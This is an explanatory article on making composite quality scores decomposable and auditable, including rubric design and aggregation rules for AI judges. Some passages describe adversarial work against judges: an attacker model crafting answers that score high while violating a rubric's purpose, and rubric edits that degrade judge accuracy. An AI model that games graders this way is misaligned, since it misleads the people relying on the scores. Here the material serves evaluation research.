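# Auditable quality scores: tracing an overall rating to its dimensions, evidence and sources

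## What makes a score decomposable and auditable

A quality score is a number or grade that sums up how good something is, such as a hospital, a country's innovation policy, a research report or a chatbot's answer. Many are composites, in which raters assess several aspects separately and a formula combines the results into one figure. Statisticians have long ranked countries this way. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) cites a 2006 review that listed more than 160 such rankings. Researchers have since begun scoring AI systems the same way, often using another AI model as the rater.

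A single score is easier to read than the separate figures it combines, but it also hides them. The handbook lists as one drawback of composites that they may disguise serious failings in some dimensions if the construction process is not transparent. A later OECD text acknowledges that users often misread these indexes because they cannot see how the indexes are built and so cannot work out what they measure.

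A score is *decomposable* when a reader can recompute the total from its parts. It is *auditable* when someone outside the team that produced it can check the parts themselves, including the documents they are based on. Neither property makes a score *valid*, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure.

### From the overall score down to the source

Suppose an organisation rates policy briefings out of 100 and publishes a 67 for one of them. The 67 is the *overall score*, the single number for the thing rated. The overall score breaks down into *dimensions*, the named aspects of quality that the organisation scores separately, such as accuracy or clarity. Each dimension contains *criteria*, which are specific questions or checks, such as whether the cost in the briefing's twelfth claim is correct. The result of each check for this briefing is a *verdict*, in the simplest case pass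 or fail.

A verdict needs an *evidence item*, which is the passage, figure or observation that settles the question. The *source* is the document or record it comes from, in a fixed version. Suppose claim 12 puts the yearly cost of a bus programme at 4.2 million, but the city's accounts show 2.4 million. The verdict is fail, the evidence item is that line of the accounts, and the source is the edition the rater opened. The edition matters because cities correct their accounts, so a reviewer who opens next year's version may find a different number.

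The *rubric* is the written set of dimensions, criteria and scoring levels. The *aggregation rule* is the formula that turns verdicts into dimension scores and dimension scores into the overall score. The *scoring record* is everything the organisation stores during scoring, including inputs, versions, verdicts, evidence items and calculations. An *AI judge* is a language model that gives verdicts or scores according to a rubric. An *outside reviewer* is a person or body that checks a score someone else produced.

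Some existing records come close to this chain. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes how an AI auditor screens tasks meant for testing AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step work on a computer. For each task, the auditor must read two to four logs of agents' attempts and cite specific steps from them. Its output includes the decision, a verdict with evidence for every criterion, and a list of the logs it consulted. A reader who doubts a verdict can check the cited step if the logs are also available.

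Rubrics differ in how finely they divide an assessment. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes holistic rubrics, which give one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which score each dimension, and atomic rubrics, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no proposition. It also calls for a good rubric to divide its criteria into mutually independent units. This is stricter than decomposability as used here, because a total can be recomputed exactly from overlapping parts. For example, if claim 12 is wrong and its citation supports nothing, a single mistake by the writer may lower the scores on two dimensions.

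### Two briefings that both score 67

In an invented example, an organisation rates two briefings on four dimensions, with 65 pass-or-fail criteria in all. A briefing's score on each dimension is the percentage of that dimension's criteria it passes. Its overall score is the weighted sum of its four dimension scores.

| Dimension | Weight | Criteria | Briefing A passes | Points for A | Briefing B passes | Points for B | Worth of one verdict |
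|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | 30 claims | 18 (60%) | 24 | 24 (80%) | 32 | 1.33 |
| Source support | 0.3 | 20 citations | 10 (50%) | 15 | 14 (70%) | 21 | 1.5 |
| Coverage | 0.2 | 10 topics | 9 (90%) | 18 | 5 (50%) | 10 | 2 |
| Clarity | 0.1 | 5 checks | 5 (100%) | 10 | 2 (40%) | 4 | 2 |
| Overall | 1.0 | 65 | 42 | **67** | 45 | **67** | |

Written out, the sums are:

- Briefing A: 0.4 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.1 × 100 = 24 + 15 + 18 + 10 = 67
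- Briefing B: 0.4 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 40 = 32 + 21 + 10 + 4 = 67

The two briefings have different strengths. Briefing A is clear and covers nearly every topic, but 12 of its 30 claims and half of its citations fail. Briefing B is much more reliable, but it leaves out half the topics and is hard to read. An official who wants to quote figures in a speech should use B. Someone who wants a quick overview might prefer A, but would need a warning about the 12 failed claims.

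These two cases are among 109 combinations of passes across the four dimensions that add up to exactly 67 under this rule. A reader who sees only the total cannot tell which combination produced it. One briefing with this score has every claim correct and 18 sound citations, but covers none of the required topics and fails every clarity check. Another has only 9 of its 30 claims correct, but has 18 sound citations, covers all ten topics and passes four clarity checks.

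The last column of the table is each dimension's weight divided by its number of criteria, multiplied by 100. For accuracy, this is 0.4 ÷ 30 × 100, or about 1.33 points per claim. Although accuracy as a whole counts four times as much as clarity, a single clarity check moves the total by 2 points and a single factual claim by only 1.33, because clarity's weight is divided among far fewer checks. Combining the same verdicts in other ways would give different point values.

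### Decomposable, auditable, valid

If the organisation publishes only the table, its score is decomposable because anyone can redo the sums, but nobody can find out which 12 claims failed in Briefing A, or why. The organisation could instead publish every verdict with its evidence and let an editor choose the overall score of 67 by intuition. A reviewer could then check all 65 verdicts but could not derive the total from them. A fully auditable overall score must also be decomposable, because reviewers need to be able to check the step from verdicts to total.

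An auditable score can still be invalid. If the organisation called its number a "trustworthiness score", the name would mislead even if every sum were right and every verdict sound, because a briefing with 9 correct claims in 30 can reach 67. Real labels can mislead in the same way. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that, according to the AI company Anthropic, its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work. On the scale behind that figure, "leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. A reader may well take the word to mean that Claude decides what to research, and recounting the 26 percent would not correct that impression.

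A conclusion can also be right without being checkable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the research-and-development section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. That criticism would hold even if the conclusion were true. The report drew on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR thought the results were weak evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

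An audit by one outsider does not make a claim auditable for everyone else. Later in 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to sensitive internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, so that METR could assess how fast the company's AI development was moving. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company's redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Readers of METR's report have to rely on METR because they can't look at the underlying data themselves.

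### Four checks and their limits

An outside reviewer can test a score in four ways, and each reaches a different part of the chain.

*Recalculation* means recomputing the score from the verdicts and the aggregation rule. If the organisation had printed 68 for Briefing A, recalculation would expose the error. The 1-point gap would also help to locate it. No single verdict is worth 1 point, so one miscopied verdict cannot be the cause, and the reviewer would look at the weights, the rounding, or several verdicts at once. Recalculation is exact and takes little effort, but it doesn't test whether the verdicts are sound. The total would still follow correctly from the answers if a judge had answered all 65 questions by tossing a coin.

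An *evidence check* traces a verdict to its evidence item and source. The reviewer opens the document, finds the passage and asks whether it supports the verdict. Software is much better suited to finding the passage than to judging its support. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes an automatic audit of medical answers that tests whether the search actually returned the records an answer cites and whether the identifiers and quotations match. The report correctly adds that this "does not establish full semantic support", since a quotation can be genuine but irrelevant. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI reasoning over patient records, likewise uses fixed rules for whatever a lookup can settle and an AI judge to decide whether the evidence supports the claim.

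Checking whether a judge's explanation logically supports its verdict is a weaker test than checking the explanation against the evidence, though the two are easy to confuse. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes a prompt for an auditor that checks only the first, for the explanation and verdict on the same rubric item. This catches explanations that contradict the verdict or are too vague to justify it. It could miss a judge that misreads 2.4 million as 4.2 million and then clearly explains why claim 12 passes, because the explanation still supports the verdict.

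Even a careful evidence check covers only the cited evidence. If the city later corrected its accounts to 4.2 million, the old line would still support the fail on claim 12, but the verdict would be wrong.

*Re-judging* means that someone else answers the same criterion for the same item, preferably without seeing the first verdict. Agreement suggests that the verdict comes from the briefing and the rubric rather than from one judge's habits. In *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026), a study of a system that answers questions about company records, people relabelled 40 answers that GPT-5 had already scored for correctness. Excluding cases marked uncertain, the two sets of labels had a weighted kappa of 0.702, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The study treats the AI scores as usable for comparing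 answers but not as absolute ground truth, which seems right given so few cases.

Re-judging cannot prove a verdict true, because two judges can make the same mistake, and a disagreement does not show which of them is wrong. In *FinReasoning* (2026), a benchmark for financial research reports, experts checked a random 20 percent of an AI judge's results for faithfulness to the rubric and grounding in evidence. Seeing the judge's output helps experts find unsupported reasoning, but it makes the check a weaker test of whether a fresh reader would have reached the same verdict. Running the same AI judge twice is a still weaker test, because it measures only how consistent that judge is.

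A *review of the design* examines whether these dimensions, criteria and weights fit the name on the score, without rechecking single verdicts. The OECD methodology for its Fiscal Advocacy Index suggests what a reviewer might look for: an agreed concept, dimensions chosen for their relevance to it, an expert group that advised on variables and weights, and separate statistical tests of validity and reliability. For the briefings, a reviewer would ask whether anyone intended a clarity check to outweigh a factual claim, and whether 9 correct claims in 30 should ever be enough for a score of 67.

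Such questions have better and worse answers, but no calculation settles them. The OECD handbook attributes the construction of composites more to the modeller's craftsmanship than to universally accepted scientific rules. It also describes the view of "non-aggregators", who would stop at a good set of separate indicators because they find the weighting arbitrary. A design review can therefore show whether a score has a reasoned basis, but it will not find individual errors such as the wrong verdict on claim 12.

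### When a language model gives the verdicts

All of this applied when people did the rating, but AI judges raise the stakes. A model can give thousands of verdicts that no person ever reads, each with a fluent explanation, so a fluent explanation is no longer good evidence of careful work. A flaw in a single AI judge can also affect every item it rates, whereas the different habits of a panel of human raters partly cancel out.

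In pilot runs for *OmniStepBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, the main AI judge gave credit that neither the logs nor the finished files supported, including nonzero scores for empty outputs. Someone who saw only the total scores would have had no reason to suspect that some outputs were empty. The benchmark now sends suspicious scores to a second judge from a different model family, and if that judge finds a score unsupported as a whole, the score drops to zero.

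Subtler faults in a judge can do as much damage. *Strictness* is a judge's tendency to score lower or higher than a reference standard. If a new version of the judge fails three more claims in each briefing, both fall from 67 to 63. Their ranking does not change, but a buyer who accepts only briefings above 65 now rejects both. *Halo* is the influence of a general impression on scores that should be separate. Briefing A is very well written, and if that leads the judge to pass six claims it should have failed, A rises from 67 to 75 and looks clearly better than B. Raters use an *anchor set*, a fixed set of items with trusted human scores, to calibrate a judge and detect changes in its scoring.

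The choice of judge can also affect a score. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), a test of AI research agents, considered having a strong language model read each long report and assign one score, which would have been cheap. It rejected this option because earlier work had found that such totals can vary noticeably between judge models on the same responses, which the paper describes as conflicting with auditable evaluation. Instead, it scores every cell of the answer by rule, partly so that people can cross-check disputed results. The paper acknowledges that this makes the scoring less flexible.

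### Reliability tracking and provenance tracing

*Design Sketches* (December 2025), from the research group Forethought, proposes reliability tracking, in which a browser widget rates public figures and organisations on their past statements and attaches health warnings to the unreliable ones. The system would collect an actor's public statements, sample claims from them, and sort the claims into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would then score whether the factual claims agree with primary sources, whether the predictions came true and whether the actor kept the promises in good time. The system would combine these scores into a reliability rating for each type of claim. Readers could browse the evaluations, inspect the scoring method and adjust it.

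Forethought considers this more or less feasible already. It estimates that a meaningful track record might take anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands of claims, and that assessing one person might cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. It is more worried about trust, because unreliable sources would have a strong incentive to call the ratings unreliable and might even set up rival tools. To address this, it says that "auditable assessment methodology, and perhaps individual assessments, are probably essential here".

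The "perhaps" in that sentence seems too weak for ratings of named people, where auditable individual assessments look closer to a requirement than to an extra. An open method gives readers the rubric and the aggregation rule, which is enough to review the design. But a politician whom the widget labels unreliable will want to know which promise it counted as broken and on what evidence, and an open method doesn't include that information. Forethought also expects a highly transparent methodology to help against lawsuits, though a court would presumably ask about the particular rating as well.

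Forethought's sketch of provenance tracing covers the lower half of the chain, from claims to their sources. A reader who taps a claim would see the citations behind it, the original data, the methodological assumptions and a reliability score for every link. Software would break documents into single claims, follow each claim's references backwards and look for circular citations. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle but warns that errors can accumulate when language models work on the output of other language models. If a tracer gets each link right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get every link in a five-link chain right only about 77% of the time.

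People may not check a score even when they can. Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut presented the sketches on a discussion forum in *Some tools for collective epistemics* (2026), and one commenter replied that browser extensions are almost never widely adopted, so the tools might work and still reach nobody. Forethought accepts that most people won't care enough to seek such tools out, but suggests that experts could use them on everyone's behalf, much as the public benefits from weather satellites without ever opening the data. That seems a reasonable hope for auditing, because one reviewer who finds a broken link can publish the finding, and readers who never opened the record can act on it.

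## Choosing dimensions and writing criteria that can be checked

An outside reviewer can check a verdict only if the criterion behind it makes clear what counts as a pass. "Is the briefing well sourced?" is too vague. One rater could say yes because the briefing has 20 citations, another could say no because half of them aren't useful, and both answers would fit the criterion. Much of the work of making a score auditable therefore happens before scoring, when the organisation decides which aspects of quality to rate and how to word the checks.

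### Holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics

The holistic rubric is the quickest of the three kinds to use, and a good rater can consider things that nobody thought to write down. But a reviewer who doubts the single grade can do little except read the briefing and grade it again.

An analytic rubric at least lets readers see that Briefing A is clear but badly sourced. Each score is still an impression, though of one dimension instead of the whole briefing. If A gets 2 out of 4 for source support, a reviewer may have no way to find out why it didn't get 3.

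An atomic rubric is the easiest kind to audit because a reviewer can dispute one yes-or-no answer without reopening the others. However, unless a criterion sets a tolerance, it treats small and large errors alike. If the accounts show that the bus programme cost 2.4 million, a briefing that gives the cost as 2.45 million fails, as does one that gives it as 4.2 million. Chen and colleagues add that such checks separate poor answers from acceptable ones better than they separate good answers from excellent ones. The rubric cannot rank two briefings that both pass every check.

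### "Well sourced", written three ways

The holistic version of the criterion is the bare phrase. For an analytic version, a useful model is the scale for evidence traceability that Ahuja (2026), in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, wrote for AI-drafted banking documents. It has six levels. At 0 the draft names no sources. At 2 it names some, but so inconsistently that a reviewer can't reliably find the passage. At 4 every substantive claim traces to a specific passage, and 5 adds that the draft clearly separates quotation from paraphrase. A five-level version for the briefings might look like this:

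| Level | What the rater finds |
|---|---|
| 0 | The briefing names no sources |
| 1 | It names sources, but fewer than half of its citations lead to a passage that supports the claim |
| 2 | At least half of the citations do, but fewer than three quarters |
| 3 | At least three quarters do, but not all |
| 4 | All of them do |

This version drops the condition about quotation because it measures something other than traceability. It also uses numbers where Ahuja uses words like "most", so that two raters who agree about the citations must assign the same level.

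Even so, the scale loses information. Briefing A has 10 sound citations out of 20 and Briefing B has 14, but both are rated level 2. One more sound citation would move B to level 3, while A could gain four and stay at level 2. Raters also differ in how they apply scales with looser wording. Ahuja had four AI judges, and no human raters, score the same drafts. Even on the dimensions where the judges agreed most, their scores correlated at only about 0.54 on average. Ahuja suggests that a later version might add yes-or-no checklists.

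For the atomic version, the rater takes one citation at a time and asks three questions in order:

1. Can the rater open the cited document, in the version the briefing used?
2. Does the citation lead to a page, table or section that deals with the claim?
3. Does that passage state the claim, including its figure, unit and year, or let the rater derive it by arithmetic alone?

The citation fails at the first "no", and the rater records which question got that answer, so a reviewer who disagrees knows which answer to check.

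These questions cover only the citations that the writer chose to include, so a writer can raise the score by deleting bad ones. If Briefing A's writer deleted its ten bad citations, the remaining ten would all pass. Source support would rise from 15 points to 30 and the overall score from 67 to 82, although the briefing would support no more of its claims than before. To prevent this, the rater should first list the claims that need a source and count a missing citation as a fail. If 20 of Briefing A's claims need a source, it scores 10 out of 20 no matter how many bad citations the writer deletes.

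### From a purpose to a written criterion

Before listing any dimensions, the organisation should write down who will use the score and for what decision. A rubric for helping an official decide whether to quote a briefing's figures will differ from one for helping a newcomer choose what to read first. Stating the purpose also brings out requirements that would otherwise go unmentioned. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a walking tour for elderly people, which implies rest breaks and accessible routes even if it mentions neither.

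When organisations skip this step, their scores measure different things under the same name. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) examines why six agencies disagree when they rate the same companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. It attributes 56% of the divergence to *measurement* (the agencies use different indicators for the same attribute), 38% to *scope* (they rate different attributes) and only 6% to *weight* (they disagree about how much an attribute should count).

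Organisations rating the briefings could differ in scope, measurement or weights. Suppose a second organisation leaves out clarity and scales up the other weights to compensate. Briefing A then gets 63 and Briefing B gets 70, so the difference in scope alone breaks the tie. If the organisation instead keeps all four dimensions but accepts any figure within 10% of the source, three more of A's claims might pass, and this difference in measurement would raise A's score to 71. In the ESG market, weights accounted for the smallest share of the disagreement between ratings, though the shares may differ in other fields.

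It helps to check each pair of dimensions on the draft list by trying to describe a briefing that would score well on one and badly on the other. If nobody can, the two dimensions probably measure the same thing. Accuracy and source support are distinct, since a briefing can be right about everything and cite nothing. The organisation should also decide in advance whether a single mistake, like the one in claim 12, can lower the score on two dimensions.

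Then comes the wording. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, a method for auditing and repairing rubrics, use five checks on each criterion and let three AI models vote on whether it passes. The checks work just as well for people. The examples below are invented:

| Check | Fails the check | Passes the check |
|---|---|---|
| It tests one thing | "The costs are correct and clearly explained" | "The yearly cost matches the city's accounts" |
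| Its conditions don't conflict | "Pass if the summary fits on one page, fail if it omits any topic" | "The summary fits on one page" |
| The rater can find the answer in the record | "The author consulted experts" | "The briefing names an expert whom the author consulted" |
| Pass and fail are concrete | "Discusses the risks adequately" | "Names at least one risk and who would bear it" |
| It is clear when it applies | "Tables give units" | "Every table gives units; a briefing without tables passes" |

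Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, a reasoning test from Meta, add that a criterion should state the correct answer. In their guidelines, they prefer "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" to the same sentence without the number. Likewise, "Claim 12 gives the right cost" would become "Claim 12 gives the cost as 2.4 million", so that the rater doesn't have to work out the answer and perhaps get it wrong.

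As far as possible, writers should finish the criteria before they see the work they will rate. The annotators for RubricBench worked from the instruction alone and never saw the candidate answers, so they could not shape the rubric to fit an answer they already liked. An organisation that rates briefings can fix the ten required topics and the wording of the claim check beforehand, but it can't list the claims until it has the briefing.

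### Pilot, repair, freeze

Two people now score the same few briefings independently. Suppose they check 20 citations. Both pass 11, both fail 5, and they split on 4, so they agree on 80%. One rater passed 14 citations and the other 12, so they would be expected to agree on 54% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57.

The four disputed citations are more useful than the 0.57. Perhaps in three of them the source gives a monthly cost and the briefing a yearly one. One rater multiplied by twelve and passed them, while the other wanted to see the yearly figure in the source. The criterion didn't cover that case, and a phrase like "derive it by arithmetic alone", used in the third question above, can fill the gap. In the fourth case a rater opened the wrong page, and rewording the criterion because of that slip would only make it longer.

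Teams that use AI judges can also use the judges' reported confidence to find unclear criteria. Patel and colleagues tested their rubrics on several judge models and rewrote the criteria on which the models repeatedly reported low confidence. This method misses any criterion that every model misreads while reporting high confidence.

Roy and colleagues test for that weakness. They give a criterion to an attacker model, which writes a response meant to score high while violating the criterion's purpose. A judge model scores the response. A separate model, which is not shown the attack strategy or the score, then decides whether the response violates that purpose. The *verified fool rate* is the share of attempts that score high and are found to be violations. In one of their examples, a rubric that asks for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers lets through a fluent reply that invents a 60-day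 return period when the shop's policy allows 30 days.

To repair a criterion, their method adds a clause on what not to reward, caps the score when a key condition fails, splits the criterion, or replaces an abstract word with something a rater can observe. It keeps an edit only if the fool rate falls on held-out cases and agreement between judges doesn't drop by more than a set amount. These repairs lowered the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, so more than a third of the attacks still worked. Agreement between judges was modest to begin with and barely changed, going from 0.531 to 0.519 on a scale interpreted like kappa's. Another repair removes criteria that detect a difference between answers without showing which is better. Length is the usual example, because many pairs of answers differ in length but people prefer the longer one only about half the time. Removing such criteria raised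 judging accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%.

Roy and colleagues also compared rubrics from six methods, and none came first on every measure. High agreement between judges did not guarantee that a rubric was hard to cheat, so a rubric with a good kappa in the pilot still needs to be checked for loopholes like the deleted citations.

After the wording of a criterion changes, the raters need new briefings to score, because the old briefings shaped the new wording and agreement on them proves little. Once a round of scoring shows that no criterion needs rewriting, the organisation gives the rubric a version number and a date, and freezes it.

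It matters that the rubric is frozen before the real scoring starts. Suppose someone sees the tie at 67 and decides that the three clarity checks B failed, out of five, were never very important. Without them B passes two out of two and rises to 73, while A stays at 67. Each deletion might sound reasonable, and a reader of the final rubric couldn't tell that it was written around the result. Small changes in wording can do similar damage. Chen and colleagues describe attacks in which natural-looking edits to a rubric cut a judge's accuracy in one target area by up to 27.9%, while its results on standard benchmarks didn't change much. If the organisation finds a serious fault after freezing the rubric, it can publish a new version, but then it has to rescore everything it wants to compare.

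### Testing whether the dimensions are distinct

A rubric can list many dimensions and still measure only a few things. Once raters have scored a few dozen items, the organisation can check for this, usually with principal component analysis. The analysis starts from a table with one row per rated item and one column per dimension. The first component is the weighted combination of columns that varies most from row to row, and each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. If a handful of components account for nearly all the variation, the dimensions largely overlap.

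In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) examined the 38 default scoring dimensions of Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, using eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios. In Petri, one AI model converses with the model under test and another scores the transcripts. Thirteen dimensions never fired, and eight more fired in fewer than 5% of transcripts. Another three fired but didn't respond to either of the differences the team was testing for. Among the remaining 14, the first component explained 52.7% of the variance, the first four reached 80%, and the first six reached 90%.

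If all *k* dimensions have the same spread and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the first component explains (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) ÷ *k* of the variance. For fourteen unrelated dimensions, that would be 1 ÷ 14, or about 7%. A share of 52.7% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49 between every pair, so the dimensions overlap heavily but are not duplicates.

The figure depends on this set-up as much as on Petri. The models under test included versions with their refusal behaviour deliberately removed, which probably made scores on many safety dimensions rise and fall together. Other scenarios might also have activated some of the inactive dimensions. Petri's defaults were offered as examples for exploring a model's behaviour, not as parts of a score. Still, some of the overlap is visible in the names, since the 14 include both "concerning" and "concerning with no mitigating factors".

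Correlation can't show why two dimensions move together. They may mean the same thing, good work may tend to be good in several ways, or the rater's general impression may be influencing both scores (halo). A controlled change gives better evidence of the cause. Gautam and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions that had their refusals removed, and small models with larger ones. Scores for "unprompted bizarre behaviour" changed with model size but hardly at all with the removal of refusals, so in this set-up the dimension was measuring something other than safety. The organisation could run a similar test on its briefings by copying each one and replacing the citations with dead links. This should sharply lower the scores for source support without changing the verdicts on accuracy.

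Two dimensions that correlate highly are sometimes still worth scoring separately. Even if accuracy and source support match in nearly every briefing, an official who needs to quote a figure will want to know about the one where they differ. But the organisation shouldn't present two such dimensions as independent confirmation of each other.

### HealthBench and the price of expert criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how chatbots answer health questions, is the best-known large example of expert-written criteria. By Chen and colleagues' count, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten for each. Criteria written for a single conversation can be very specific. If someone describes chest pain, a criterion might require the reply to recommend emergency care, which a reviewer can check in seconds, while a general rubric would require only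 that the advice be safe.

Others have since carried the approach into law, finance and research. ProfBench barred its 38 experts from using language models while they wrote. Its comparison suggests a reason for this rule, which is that scores come out too high when the same model writes the rubric and scores against it. GIM extends HealthBench-style grading to general reasoning, with rubrics for 528 of its 820 problems and a median of six criteria per rubric. *RubriX* (2026) uses HealthBench as one of the human-labelled sets on which it compares judge models.

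This work takes a lot of time. Patel and colleagues estimate that GIM took about 11 person-hours per problem, including the problem itself, the reference answer and the reviews, or roughly 9,000 hours in total. ResearchRubrics, a test for AI-written research reports, took more than 2,800 hours for about 2,600 criteria. Nearly two fifths of those criteria cover things that users expect but never ask for, which someone without experience in the field is most likely to leave out.

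### Rubrics written by models

Letting a language model write the rubric would save those hours, and Zhang and colleagues measured how much this reduces accuracy. Their benchmark, RubricBench, contains 1,147 pairs of answers, and people have already decided which answer in each pair is better. A judge model has to pick the better answer, first with no rubric, then with a rubric it wrote itself, and then with one that people wrote. Two annotators drafted each human rubric separately, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts and kept only what both supported. The judge and its settings stayed the same, so any difference in accuracy came from the rubric.

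Human-written rubrics raised accuracy by 27% on average, which most likely means percentage points, because judges that used model-written rubrics got only about 58% right. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) later found a similar gap on the same pairs, with a judge that scored 59.0% using its own rubrics and 83.1% using the human ones. GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested as a direct judge, did no better with a rubric it had written (60.3%) than with none (61.1%).

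The advantage is probably smaller in everyday use. For RubricBench, Zhang and colleagues picked some pairs that would mislead a careless judge, such as those where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. They picked others because AI judges had reasoned badly about them. RubricBench is therefore a good test of whether a rubric can help a judge with difficult pairs, but it doesn't measure how often such pairs occur.

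Sun and colleagues think the problem is that models treat a rubric as a general description of a good answer. Models list criteria such as clarity and completeness, which both answers in a close pair satisfy. People write down the specific mistake that one of the answers is likely to contain, such as leaving out a safety warning.

A bad rubric can also be worse than none. Chen and colleagues report that in an experiment by Shen and colleagues (2026) on JudgeBench, another test built from pairs of answers, naively generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%. GPT-4o is an old model by now, so the size of the fall may not carry over to newer ones, but the causes identified are not specific to one model. According to Sun and colleagues' summary, Shen and colleagues found that the rubrics missed finer points of quality and contained overlapping criteria that counted the same thing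 twice.

People don't have to write every rubric by hand. Sun and colleagues built a bank of criteria by having a model study about 36,600 pairs of answers and identify what distinguished the preferred answer in each. With criteria from that bank, the same judge reached 82.8%, almost level with the human rubrics, though it stayed behind on safety questions (83.8% against 92.5%). The training pairs came from HelpSteer3, which also supplied some of RubricBench's test pairs. The team removed overlapping text, but the two sets may still be similar enough to inflate the result. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) favours automation more strongly. In matches between rubrics for long research answers, its automated method won 70% of the time, compared with 40% for rubrics that a model wrote from its own knowledge and 28% for human-written ones. A win rate between rubrics doesn't measure a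 judge's accuracy, so these figures don't contradict RubricBench, but they do show that having a person write a rubric doesn't guarantee its quality.

A small organisation could sensibly have a model draft the criteria, have someone who knows the subject trim them and make them more precise, and use a different model as the judge.

### What a fixed list misses

Suppose two briefings receive identical verdicts on all 65 criteria, but someone who works for the bus company wrote one of them. Every aggregation rule gives them the same score, because no criterion covers conflicts of interest. A holistic rater who noticed the conflict would mark that briefing down. A checklist can make raters less likely to notice it, because it directs their attention to the listed criteria and, by implication, away from everything else.

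Some evidence also suggests that experts recognise quality they can't break into parts. Chen and colleagues report that in JudgmentBench, a test on expert legal work, rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.150 with the true order of quality, while asking which of two pieces was better gave 0.908. This gap is a reason to be cautious about rating legal work with a checklist. However, pairwise comparison gives an outside reviewer a ranking without the reasons for it.

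*CARMO* (Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the objection a mathematical form. Chen and colleagues describe its theorem as showing that, for any fixed, finite set of criteria, some true standard of quality has zero correlation with the rubric's scores. For example, suppose six briefings are scored on the four dimensions, giving four columns of six numbers, and "true quality" is a fifth column that may hold any six numbers. Requiring the fifth column to average zero and to be uncorrelated with each of the other four puts five linear conditions on six unknowns, so there is always a solution other than all zeros. Changing the weights doesn't help, because every weighted sum of the four columns is also uncorrelated with that solution.

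The argument assumes that the criteria stay fixed and that the true standard could be anything. The result depends mainly on the second assumption. The fifth column might rank a briefing full of errors above a correct one, and no official wants a score that tracks it. So the theorem shows that no finite rubric suits every conceivable standard, but not that a given rubric fails the standard its users hold. It doesn't favour holistic grades either, since they are also one column of numbers and some standard is uncorrelated with them too. Chen and colleagues also claim that the chance of a fixed rubric staying aligned approaches zero as tasks become more diverse. That claim depends on how likely the different standards are, which the existence of a bad one doesn't establish.

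Gupta and colleagues' remedy is to generate new criteria for each question. This helps when tasks differ, but reviewers no longer have a fixed rubric that they can study once and apply everywhere. Zhang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both set the criteria for each task before anyone sees an answer to it. Doing the same, and storing the criteria with the verdicts, partly solves this problem.

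The organisation that rates briefings can keep its fixed list and still use holistic judgement. Each rater writes down an overall grade and a one-sentence explanation before opening the checklist. The grade doesn't count toward the 67. But when a briefing passes nearly every check and an experienced rater still distrusts it, the rater's explanation may reveal a criterion to add to the next version of the list.

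## Combining the dimensions into one rating

After the raters have answered every criterion in the frozen rubric, each briefing has four percentages. Briefing A has 60 for accuracy, 50 for source support, 90 for coverage and 100 for clarity. Briefing B has 80, 70, 50 and 40. The organisation still has to choose a rule for combining them. One common rule produces the tie at 67, two others put A first, and two more put B first.

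### Four rules applied to the two briefings

The *weighted arithmetic mean* is the weighted sum that gave both briefings 67. It allows a gain in one dimension to offset a loss in another at a fixed rate. With weights of 0.4 for accuracy and 0.1 for clarity, four extra points of clarity make up for one lost point of accuracy, however low accuracy already is.

The *weighted geometric mean* raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. For Briefing A that is 60^0.4 × 50^0.3 × 90^0.2 × 100^0.1, or 64.8. Dimensions can still make up for each other, but the lower a score is, the more the others must rise to offset each further point it loses.

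The *minimum* is simply the lowest of the four scores, and weights play no part in it.

A *pass floor* is a threshold on one critical dimension. A briefing that scores below it fails, whatever its other scores. A floor only sorts briefings into passes and fails, so the organisation needs a second rule if it also wants to rank the briefings that pass.

| Rule | Briefing A | Briefing B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
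| Arithmetic mean, stated weights | 67 | 67 | Tie |
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 75 | 60 | A |
| Geometric mean, stated weights | 64.8 | 65.3 | B |
| Minimum | 50 (source support) | 40 (clarity) | A |
| Accuracy floor of 70% | Fails | Passes | B |

B's lead under the geometric mean is too small to rely on, because one more correct claim would raise A's score to 66.3 and put A ahead.

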